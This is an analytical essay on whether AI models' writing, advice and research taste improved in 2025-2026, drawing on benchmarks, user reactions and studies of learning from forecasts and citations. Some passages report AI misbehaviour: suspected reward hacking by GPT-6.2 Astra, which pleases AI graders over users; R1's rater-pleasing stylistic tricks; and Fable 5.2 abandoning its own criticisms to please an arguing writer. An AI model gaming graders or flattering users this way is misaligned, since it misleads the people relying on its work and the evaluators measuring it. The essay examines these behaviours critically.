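Praise for a model's writing needs particular care. DeepSeek's R1 impressed many readers in early 2025, including Biddulph, but the blogger Nostalgebraist later analysed its fiction and found it full of what he called the "eyeball kick", a flashy image that impresses readers before they have time to ask what it means. In one story quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, a boy's laughter pools on the floorboards "like liquid amber". The essay proposes that a fairly small model under strong pressure to please untrained raters will learn a few tricks that work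 on them. A reader who has seen about ten samples recognizes the style at once.

That account of R1's training is partly a guess. If it's correct, it refines the source claim. Rewards can quickly raise a small model's writing scores by teaching it tricks, but the model lacks the capacity to do what the tricks imitate, so the improvement disappears as readers see more of its writing. A blind comparison of one story from each model wouldn't show this.

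### Scores rose again in 2026

LifeVal, OpenAI's test of everyday tasks, offers the best comparison between the two periods because OpenAI has published scores for models from both. OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people about where they wanted an assistant's help, then asked about 100 users to write tasks and criteria for judging them. Someone who proposed a financial planning task, for instance, was expected to have worked with a financial adviser for several years. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, which carries a CNN report, lists scores of 49.3% for GPT-5.2 and 80% for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026.

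Several of the tasks resemble the advice on McLaughlin's list. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1% on finding a kindergarten for a family that had moved and 90.4% on planning meals for a parent newly diagnosed with diabetes. Doing either well requires weighing a particular family's needs against one another, and no answer key could cover every family.

The gain is about as large as one would expect from the source claim, but OpenAI did more than improve the base model. OpenAI says in its announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026), that it used LifeVal over the past year "to measure and improve" its models. A developer that works towards a test for a year will usually do better on it. The tasks also require a model to browse websites and fill in forms, so a model that clicks more reliably can score higher with the same judgment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports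 in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, the scoring code or any margins of error.

The next table sets the published gains side by side. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison of their scores.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Gain in points | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | GPT-5 Thinking, 38.8% | GPT-5.2 Thinking, 70.9% | 32.1 | 4 |
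| LifeVal | GPT-5.2, 49.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 80% | 30.7 | 9 |
| GDPval v2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | 6.2 | 2 |

These results don't suggest that open-ended work began to improve faster once pretraining sped up. The largest monthly gain came while pretraining was flat. GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, uses longer projects from consulting, finance and design, so its points may be harder to earn. Companies also tend to publish the tests on which their new models have improved most, which makes progress look fast in every period.

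OpenAI also changed its post-training for this kind of work. It says that GPT-6 Astra combined better use of computers with "targeted training" for professional settings, and that it trained GPT-6.2 Astra to produce documents closer to what lawyers, accountants and salespeople expect. OpenAI describes the newer model's writing as more direct, with "fewer generic takeaways and less filler". The model's gains in law were measured on a test that rewards finding the relevant facts and meeting every requirement of a brief. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), an invented citation or other material factual error reduces the score for a whole assignment to zero on the main measure. That rule is sensible for legal work, but it mostly tests how careful the model is.

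Size doesn't predict the scores well either. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two November models, outscored GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal at about a seventh of the cost. A better base model, better post-training or imitation of a larger model's answers could explain that. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's advice to developers, likewise lists "clear, natural writing" as a strength of GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster and cheaper model, and recommends GPT-6 Astra for the most demanding reasoning, coding and professional work.

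### High intelligence and low wisdom

GPT-6.2 Astra should be the best case for the source claim, since no model OpenAI sells has a better base by the company's measure. But users in its first days were mostly disappointed. In his survey of reactions, Mowshowitz writes that the model has very high intelligence and "very low wisdom". He says it solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted, a kind of failure he had thought no longer happened.

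Every, a media and software company that tests new models on its staff's own work, was harsher. No one on its 30-person team loved the model, and nobody who tried it switched back to it. The team called it "a real step back for writing". The model designed well but couldn't vary its designs, and it stopped too early when asked to build a complete program.

These judgments come from experienced users working on real tasks, so they are more relevant than most benchmarks. But the reviewers knew which model they were using, and most compared it with its strongest competitors, whereas testing the stall claim requires a comparison with GPT-5.2. Someone who has spent the autumn with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 may find GPT-6.2 Astra tiresome even if it gives much better advice than GPT-5.2 did. Every's phrase "step back" does imply that some earlier model wrote better, though the quoted passage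 doesn't name it.

Some of the complaints seem to be about the model's habits rather than its ability. According to OpenAI's advice to developers, as summarized in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model is brief by default. On long tasks, it may leave abbreviations and jargon from its reasoning in the final answer. When a user's intent is unclear, it may propose a next step and wait, which could be why Every saw builds stop too soon.

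As a remedy, OpenAI suggests that developers tell the model to write for a reader who hasn't followed its progress, to make reasonable assumptions that it can reverse, and to keep going. If a sentence in the prompt is enough to fix the prose, the model already had the ability and its post-training left it with the wrong defaults. But a wise adviser would notice without being told that a reader couldn't follow their shorthand, and noticing this is a good example of the skill that people found missing.

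Mowshowitz suspects reward hacking. He writes that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will value, which may not be what the user wanted, and that it often does more than the user asked. One would expect this from heavy training on rubric rewards whose judges make consistent mistakes. But he infers reward hacking from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI has not said how much of its training used such judges.

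The same survey also contains contrary evidence. Anna Salamon, who has spent years teaching reasoning skills, praised the model's "detailed incisive thoughts" and found it readable. One programmer rated it equal to the leading Claude models in intelligence, worse in judgment and much better at writing clearly. Another user liked how it handled some open-ended questions. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave it 37.6% for alignment, up from a previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it showed some understanding of what people want by asking permission before acting and keeping personal data private.

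Much of the enthusiasm came from people working on mathematics, proofs and other hard technical problems. One said the model had finished a project he had been working on with Opus 5.5 for two months. The praise was for work where answers can be checked and the complaints were about work where they can't, which is roughly what we would expect if the no-transfer claim were true. The reactions fit the source claim much less well, because under that claim a much better base model should have improved both kinds of work.

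Altman more or less conceded the point at launch. He wrote that OpenAI had "more work ahead" on making its models nice to work with, and would give it priority in upcoming releases. He had given a similar explanation for nearly the same problem ten months earlier, in January, when OpenAI's base model was much weaker.

### Research taste

GPT-6.2 Astra did do well on one test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures how well models choose experiments in AI research. Each of its eight tasks sets a fixed problem, such as selecting text for pretraining or predicting human preferences. The model being tested describes an experiment, and a separate model writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The tested model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on a single graphics processor or 120 hours have passed. Every tested model works with the same coding model,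 so differences in programming skill should matter little.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions and without AI help in designing experiments. They compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Their main measure, the "compute multiplier", is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models they tested, averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

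The timing seems to support the source claim. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months (1.8-fold growth a year) until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and about every 3 months (16-fold growth a year) afterwards. This speedup came just before OpenAI's base models began to improve again.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, which show no such break. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1, final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the entire period. Suppose one model needs all 40 hours to match the expert, while its successor does so in 10 and finishes with a score of 1.2. The compute multiplier rises from 1 to 4, but the final score rises by only a fifth. Models in 2026 became much quicker at matching experts, but their final scores improved no faster than before.

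The trend also combines models from several companies. The leading model when the paper appeared came from Anthropic, which has published no figures for its base models. Longer training on tasks with many steps could have sped up the search for good experiments just as well as better pretraining could.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out after those tests. Mowshowitz reports that it took first place with a score above the trend. However, he thinks the test may measure experimental design more than taste, and that leaked information may have helped the model. He notes that Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, finds serious problems with the test.

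A more basic reason not to treat TasteVal as a test of judgment in the sense used here is that its tasks end in a number. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, so a developer could train on similar ones using checkable rewards. A Researcher's poor choice shows up in the results within hours, whereas someone who follows poor career advice may not find out for years.

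When the only standard is what experienced people think, models do much worse. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test kept 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. People agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, but with so few pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so its true rate could be close to the 50% expected from guessing. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, found that leading models were poor at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest, though it cautioned that citations may be a bad measure of quality.

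The contrast between 2.3 times an expert's speed and near-chance performance suggests that models are better at searching when they can see results than at judging when they can't. But some of the proposals the experts liked would presumably have failed, so a model that disagreed with them might sometimes have been right.

Tests of taste are also easy to get wrong, so a rising score may not reflect better taste. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined their own pilot, in which three experts compared 250 pairs of designs and other creative work. The preferred item came first so often that a program that always picked the first item would have scored 95.6%, and one that used clues in the file names would have scored 91.2%. After Wu and Zeng's team randomized the order, all five models tested still scored 100% on pairs from the craft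 categories, such as book and brand design, because those pairs were too easy.

### Other companies' models

Anthropic and Google have not published losses for their base models, so outsiders can't divide their history into flat and steep periods, but their models can still be compared with others. According to Mowshowitz's survey, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are level on Epoch AI's index of general ability and nearly tied on the index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. Yet many users strongly prefer Claude for writing and open-ended work, which again suggests that judgment depends on something besides general ability. However, the indexes draw mostly on tasks with definite answers, so they could miss an advantage in Claude's base model.

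Feedback on writing, one of the tasks on McLaughlin's list, may have improved in mid-2026. In *AI #176 Part 1*, published in July, Mowshowitz said he trusted Anthropic's Fable as his fact checker and copy editor, whereas he had never found Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 good enough to be worth the trouble. The AI theorist and novelist Eliezer Yudkowsky still saw giant mistakes in Fable's plots and fiction but thought it was much better than older models. Another user was impressed by the model's first story until it wrote similar ones. Mowshowitz also complained that AI prose, especially Claude's, was becoming harder to read as it became more common.

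An editor also needs to know when to hold firm. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste*, the author describes sending the essay to Fable 5.2, which immediately found five flaws. When he argued back, the model conceded all five, which he takes as proof that it had no real standards. The criticisms may have been bad, in which case the model was right to concede but wrong to make them, or they may have been good and the model dropped them to please him. Either way, a writer couldn't rely on its verdict. Training on preference rewards might well encourage models to give way like this, since most people enjoy winning an argument.

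Google's models appear only briefly in these comparisons. Mowshowitz ranks Gemini Neon behind Fable and others on GDPx, a benchmark that GPT-6.2 Astra leads, mostly through gains in science-heavy fields. OpenAI's claim to lead Anthropic in professional work needs some care. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test called Agents' Last Exam, but IBTimes UK points out that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks while Fable's covers only 113, because the organizers excluded tasks on which a fallback model had taken over.

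The most striking 2026 result on an open-ended skill is a June study in which AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, a level well above GPT-4's. The study came after pretraining had sped up at OpenAI, but post-training alone had already made models much more persuasive, so we can't simply credit the result to better base models. Debaters also don't have to decide which side is right, as advisers do, because they already know which side to argue.

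### What the timing can settle

The record is enough to reject McLaughlin's forecast that AI would stay stuck at GPT-4's level, at least for some skills. While pretraining slowed, OpenAI's products made large gains in professional work, health advice and persuasion. Even if half of each gain came from polish, length and better formatting, a good deal of progress would remain.

The forecast holds up better for writing. The prose of OpenAI's models improved and then got worse during the flat years of pretraining, and at the end of those years its chief executive still compared it with that of the one model with a larger and better base. None of these tests cover comforting a hurt friend, writing a hit philosophy paper or making sense of a social trend. Those skills might have stayed the same while the ones that companies measure and sell improved.

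The timing is much weaker evidence for 2026, because base models, post-training and reasoning all improved together, and any of them could explain a higher score on LifeVal. The timing is also harder to interpret if a company trains its small models on a large model's answers. Some of the benefit of pretraining at scale will then appear in products that had only modest pretraining themselves, and it may appear months later. A company could even keep its best base model private and use it only to generate training data for other models.

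The disappointing reception of GPT-6.2 Astra is more informative, because every company wants to report the opposite. It shows that a much better base model doesn't guarantee better writing or a better sense of what people want, though the better base may still help, since poor post-training could be hiding abilities that the model has. Altman has promised to make the next releases nicer to work with, and they could help show whether post-training is the problem. If OpenAI keeps the same base model and its writing and advice improve sharply, the ability was already there. If they improve only a little until a better base arrives, the claim that judgment comes from pretraining will look stronger.

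## Can judgment improve beyond the human text it was learned from?

OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, but pretraining draws on a finite amount of human writing. Even with unlimited human writing, a model might end up no wiser than the people who wrote it.

### How much human text is left?

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate when training will use up the public supply of text. A later revision estimates that web pages indexed by search engines held 510 trillion tokens of text in 2024, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think developers can use only 10% to 40% of this text without hurting a model, but that training on the same text several times is as useful as training once on three to five times as much. After both adjustments, the supply is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens.

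The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens at the time and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. A fortyfold increase at that rate takes 4.2 years, which gives a median date of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032. Developers may get there sooner if they train models on more text than is compute-optimal for their size, so that a smaller model can handle the work when people use it. Patel and Han say leading models now train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount.

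The forecast is old for this field, and its range is wide. OpenAI made its gains in 2026, the first year of that range, so the limit on human text had not yet stopped the company's progress.

A token count is also a poor measure of how much judgment remains to be learned. Villalobos and colleagues cite research in which repeating text and adding computer code made up for losing as much as three-quarters of the text. Code may maintain a model's general performance, but it contains no examples of consoling someone. Villalobos and colleagues also estimate that the whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens of text, six times the indexed amount. People probably do much of their comforting and career advising in private messages, so developers may not be able to freely use the text that would teach those skills best.

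Developers can also train on synthetic text, but whether it adds judgment depends on where its information comes from. Suppose a model rewrites the advice column about the brother's unpaid loan and adds an explanation of why the reply begins with the family dinners. If the explanation is right, the next model can learn from one column what it might otherwise have needed hundreds of columns to infer. But the first model can explain only what it has already learned, and it passes any mistakes in its explanation on to the next model.

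Selecting among a model's replies can add new judgment to the training text. If a model writes eight replies and an experienced adviser keeps one, the choice adds up to $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of the adviser's judgment. If the same model chooses, training on the result mostly spreads judgment the model already had, as in the experiments where a model learned to write stories from its own comparisons.

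### Why imitation can beat the average writer

A model that imitates people can do better than their average, because it learns to imitate many different writers and its developers can direct it to imitate the best ones. One way is to fine-tune it on books by acclaimed authors.

A model can also average out people's mistakes. Suppose three judges each pick the better of two essays 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

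$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

So the majority is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of its members. With eleven such judges, it is right 92% of the time.

A language model trained on all three judges can reproduce the result of this vote without anyone setting one up. If two of the judges prefer the first essay, the model gives that answer a probability of two-thirds. How often it picks that answer depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among its possible answers. At a temperature of 1, the model follows its probabilities exactly, so it picks the first essay two times in three and is right 70% of the time overall, like a single judge. At a temperature near zero, it almost always gives the most probable answer, which is the majority's, and is right 78.4% of the time.

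Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Transcendence* and tested it on chess. They trained small models on the moves of human games from the website Lichess, without including the players' ratings or marking which moves were good. One model was trained only on games by players rated below 1000, and another only on games by players rated below 1300. At a temperature near zero, both played at a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on games by players rated below 1500, did not surpass those players.

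Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. Weak players blunder in different ways, so a crowd of them resembles one better player who makes random mistakes. Games by players rated up to 1500 varied less, which left fewer errors to cancel out. Lowering the temperature improved the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, so much of the benefit came from avoiding occasional blunders. They add that the result is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

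The effect can be very strong when people make different errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues invented a world of fictional facts and simulated 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of them. A model trained on the experts' writing was right more than 80% of the time. About 20 experts agreed on each true answer, while the other 80 or so disagreed with one another.

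They also found that a model can outdo every expert when each one writes mostly about what they know. The model can learn law from lawyers and medicine from doctors, even if each group is often wrong about the other's subject. In further tests, they used questions that required combining two facts that no single expert knew. A model can answer these if it learns how facts of each kind fit together.

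### Shared mistakes and rare insights

People often make the same errors about advice, taste and social trends. Suppose a popular misconception makes every judge wrong on the same fifth of questions, and each judge is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall, but a vote helps much less than it would if their errors were independent.

| Number of judges | Right if all errors are independent | Right if a fifth of questions involve a shared misconception |
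|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 80.0% |

Adding more judges cannot raise the last column above 80%. If most people wrongly think that a grieving friend wants to be cheered up, a model that follows the majority will make that mistake every time. Synthetic text can make the problem worse, because a million rewrites by one model repeat that model's judgment a million times.

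Voting discards rare insights along with rare mistakes. If one columnist in a hundred notices that a letter about money is really about loneliness, the other 99 outvote her. A model can recover her answer only if something in the text, such as the quality of her other columns, helps it predict who will be right.

The effect on prose may be even worse. The most probable next phrase is often a cliché, because so many writers have used it, and a writer who always chose such phrases would be dull. In chess, by contrast, the most common move in a position is often good.

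### Learning from forecasts that resolve

Silver and Sutton propose that models learn from real-world consequences. One reason to want this is that outcomes can correct a mistake that everyone shares. Forecasting is a good test of their proposal because it requires weighing incomplete evidence, but each question eventually has a right answer.

Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score. For a question with several possible outcomes, it is

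$$\sum_k (p_k - o_k)^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.26 if the first wins and 1.26 if the third does. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities, so the reward encourages a model to learn how confident to be as well as what to expect.

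An early attempt, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), tested a group of trained models on 1,265 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The models beat leading reasoning models of the time in both accuracy and calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

Betting sites supply too few questions for large-scale training, and a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question gets rewarded half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues therefore had models turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. They used these questions to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025. Its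 calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. But when they rewarded only accuracy, calibration got worse.

In a later experiment, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events. For each event, the model searched a news archive for its own evidence and made a forecast on one or several dates before the result. All the events took place after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorized them. The table shows its results on two collections of questions about later events, from March to May 2026.

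| Model | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained with Chandak and colleagues' method | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| Trained with AlphaBet | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, not trained for this | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

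Training on outcomes brought an older open model close to a newer commercial one. To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues gave the same readers the articles found by the trained and untrained versions. The trained version's articles lowered readers' Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016 (lower is better). When both versions forecast from the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities. But the trained version also scored better by 0.035 when neither saw any articles, so more than half of the 0.06 improvement may reflect better general habits, such as avoiding overconfidence.

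None of the models they tested beat the human crowd. Taking natural logarithms, the untrained model gave the actual outcome about 48% as much probability as the crowd did, on average, and the trained one about 67%. These weren't the strongest models of late 2026, and the method doesn't limit a model to the crowd's level. Still, this experiment shows a model getting closer to human performance, whereas Silver and Sutton claim that experience will take models past it.

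The gains also don't always carry over to other forecasting problems. Chandak and colleagues' method helped GLM-4.5-Air slightly on FutureX but worsened its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo. Ye and colleagues think this is because the method trains a model on evidence it didn't collect itself. After training, the model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4.

Advice is even harder to check than a forecast, which has one result that everyone can see, because nobody sees how the career a person turned down would have gone. Learning from outcomes also takes time and many repetitions. Transformer reports that the driving system of Waymo, the robotaxi company, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. No one can yet simulate billions of careers, so a model would have to learn from far fewer cases, each affected by luck and by what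 kind of person asked for advice.

### Learning research taste from citations

A researcher's choice of project can also take years to show results. Citations give a rough measure of how it turned out, and there are millions of old papers to learn from. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period. They gave models the titles and abstracts and rewarded them for picking the more cited paper in each pair. They then tested whether the skill carried over to newer papers, other fields and other measures of quality.

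| Test | 4 billion parameters, before | After | 30 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 58.1% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 64.7% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics citations, after training only on computer science | 51.8% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Peer-review scores | 65.3% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 70.5% | 82.6% | 78.1% | 86.3% |

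The skill generalized well beyond the papers used in training. The models also improved by 8 to 12 points when both papers were linked to the same researcher or covered similar topics, so they weren't just learning to recognize famous names or fashionable subjects. But some of the skill was specific to a field. The smaller model scored 74.1% on physics papers when its training included physics, and 60.6% when its training didn't.

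Part of the improvement may come from handling the test format better. Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model picked the correct paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always picked the paper shown first would score zero. Their smallest model started at 5.3%, so much of its 57-point gain must have come from losing a preference for one position.

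Post-training and pretraining scale both mattered. The 4-billion-parameter model with this post-training beat the 30-billion-parameter model without it by almost 8 points. But within the older Qwen2.5 family, larger models scored higher after the same training, from 61.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 81.5% at 32 billion.

Judging papers is easier than proposing good research. Tong and colleagues used their judge, which was trained on citations, to reward another model for its research ideas. Three leading language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when an untrained judge supplied the reward, so learning from citations added only 8.5 points. Nobody carried out the proposed research, and the three evaluators may share the judge's preference for ideas that sound important.

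In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model on computer science papers in a similar way. They compared its ideas with those in real papers with the same research goal, and gave more weight to comparisons with highly cited papers. The share of its ideas rated impactful was 30.7% at the start, 26.6% after it imitated ideas from published papers and 51.7% after reinforcement learning. The imitation stage included papers that almost nobody had cited, so the drop shows the effect of copying ordinary work, and we can't infer from it how the model would do if it copied only the best.

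These results support Silver and Sutton less strongly than the forecasting results do, because citations are chosen by other researchers, while an election's result doesn't depend on what forecasters think. A model that learns from citations can become better than one researcher at predicting what the field will value, but if the whole field is wrong, the model will probably be wrong too. Tong and colleagues accept that some important papers go uncited for years.

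A different experiment suggests that models still lack some of the taste that a research leader needs. Li and colleagues, whose expert-based rubrics improved models' academic writing, also asked an AI agent to design tests that would challenge other agents. When the agent chose the subject and design alone, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the resulting test, so the test was nearly useless. When people specified in detail what to measure and how, and supplied source material, Claude scored 66 on one test and 84 on another. One-sentence instructions helped less, and Claude scored 83 and 91. The comparison relies on a single run without human help, and the detailed instructions supplied knowledge as well as taste. But the experiment does test whether a model can choose what is worth doing, which a citation benchmark doesn't measure.

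### Does taste require control over what one explores?

One argument that circulated in 2026 is that this weakness comes from how models learn. On this view, training strengthens whatever a learner used to reach a rewarded result. A student who carries out an experiment therefore learns to carry out experiments, and also learns which questions are worth asking if they chose the question themselves. During pretraining, a model only predicts text that other people selected and wrote, so it chooses nothing itself. By the time reinforcement learning lets it act, according to this argument, most of the network is committed to predicting other people. Later training can improve what the network has already learned but can't easily add a new point of view, so pretraining limits how good the model's judgment can become.

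On this account, the lack of a clear reward is a secondary problem. People develop literary and mathematical taste from slow, unreliable feedback because they learn to evaluate their own attempts. The best taste also includes a willingness to reject what everyone else believes, as Einstein did when he gave up the idea that time is the same for all observers. Someone who learned only by predicting others would have little practice at rejecting their beliefs.

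Much of the support for this argument comes from analogy. Held and Hein raised pairs of kittens in which one walked around and the other rode in a small carriage, so that both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement. Other analogies draw on findings that students often learn more from an explanation if they have first struggled with the problem, and that a child's brain loses many of its early connections as it matures. These findings make the argument plausible, but none of them involves a language model, and learning to coordinate sight and movement is very different from learning to choose a research project.

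Direct evidence about language models is limited, and some of it is hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining sets a limit on judgment that later training barely changes. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason at length from a simple reward, and unpublished experiments reportedly found that post-trained models can recognize their own writing and plan ahead in ways that base models don't. Both results suggest that letting a model act changes it, and that post-training can produce substantial new behaviour.

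The forecasting experiment offers somewhat better support. Ye and colleagues' model controlled its own searches during training and improved more than one trained on evidence gathered by others. But the two methods also differed in their questions, rewards and forecast dates, and better searching accounted for only a small part of the gain.

The best reply to the claim that taste requires control over the whole process comes from the work on citations. Tong and colleagues' judge chose none of the papers it learned from and never carried out a research project, though it wasn't completely passive, since it wrote its own reasoning. It still became much better at recognizing which work other scientists would value, including work in unfamiliar fields, and a 4-billion-parameter model gained 19 points this way. The differences between trained models of different sizes fit the idea that pretraining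 limits what later training can achieve, but the limit clearly leaves room for large gains.

That reply works for taste that a field already shares. It doesn't show that a model could recognize an idea that most of the field would at first reject and later accept, because predicting citations mainly rewards agreement. Researchers could test this by training a judge only on papers published before a major change of view, then having it rank the papers that led to the change against more conventional work from the same years. The base model's training data would also have to predate the change, because otherwise the judge might already contain information about who turned out to be right.

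Researchers could adapt the kitten experiment to test the role of control. One model would choose research questions, run the experiments and learn from the results. A copy would train on the same record without choosing anything. If the first model then picked better projects than the copy in a new field, it would have learned something from controlling its exploration that it could not have learned from the record alone.
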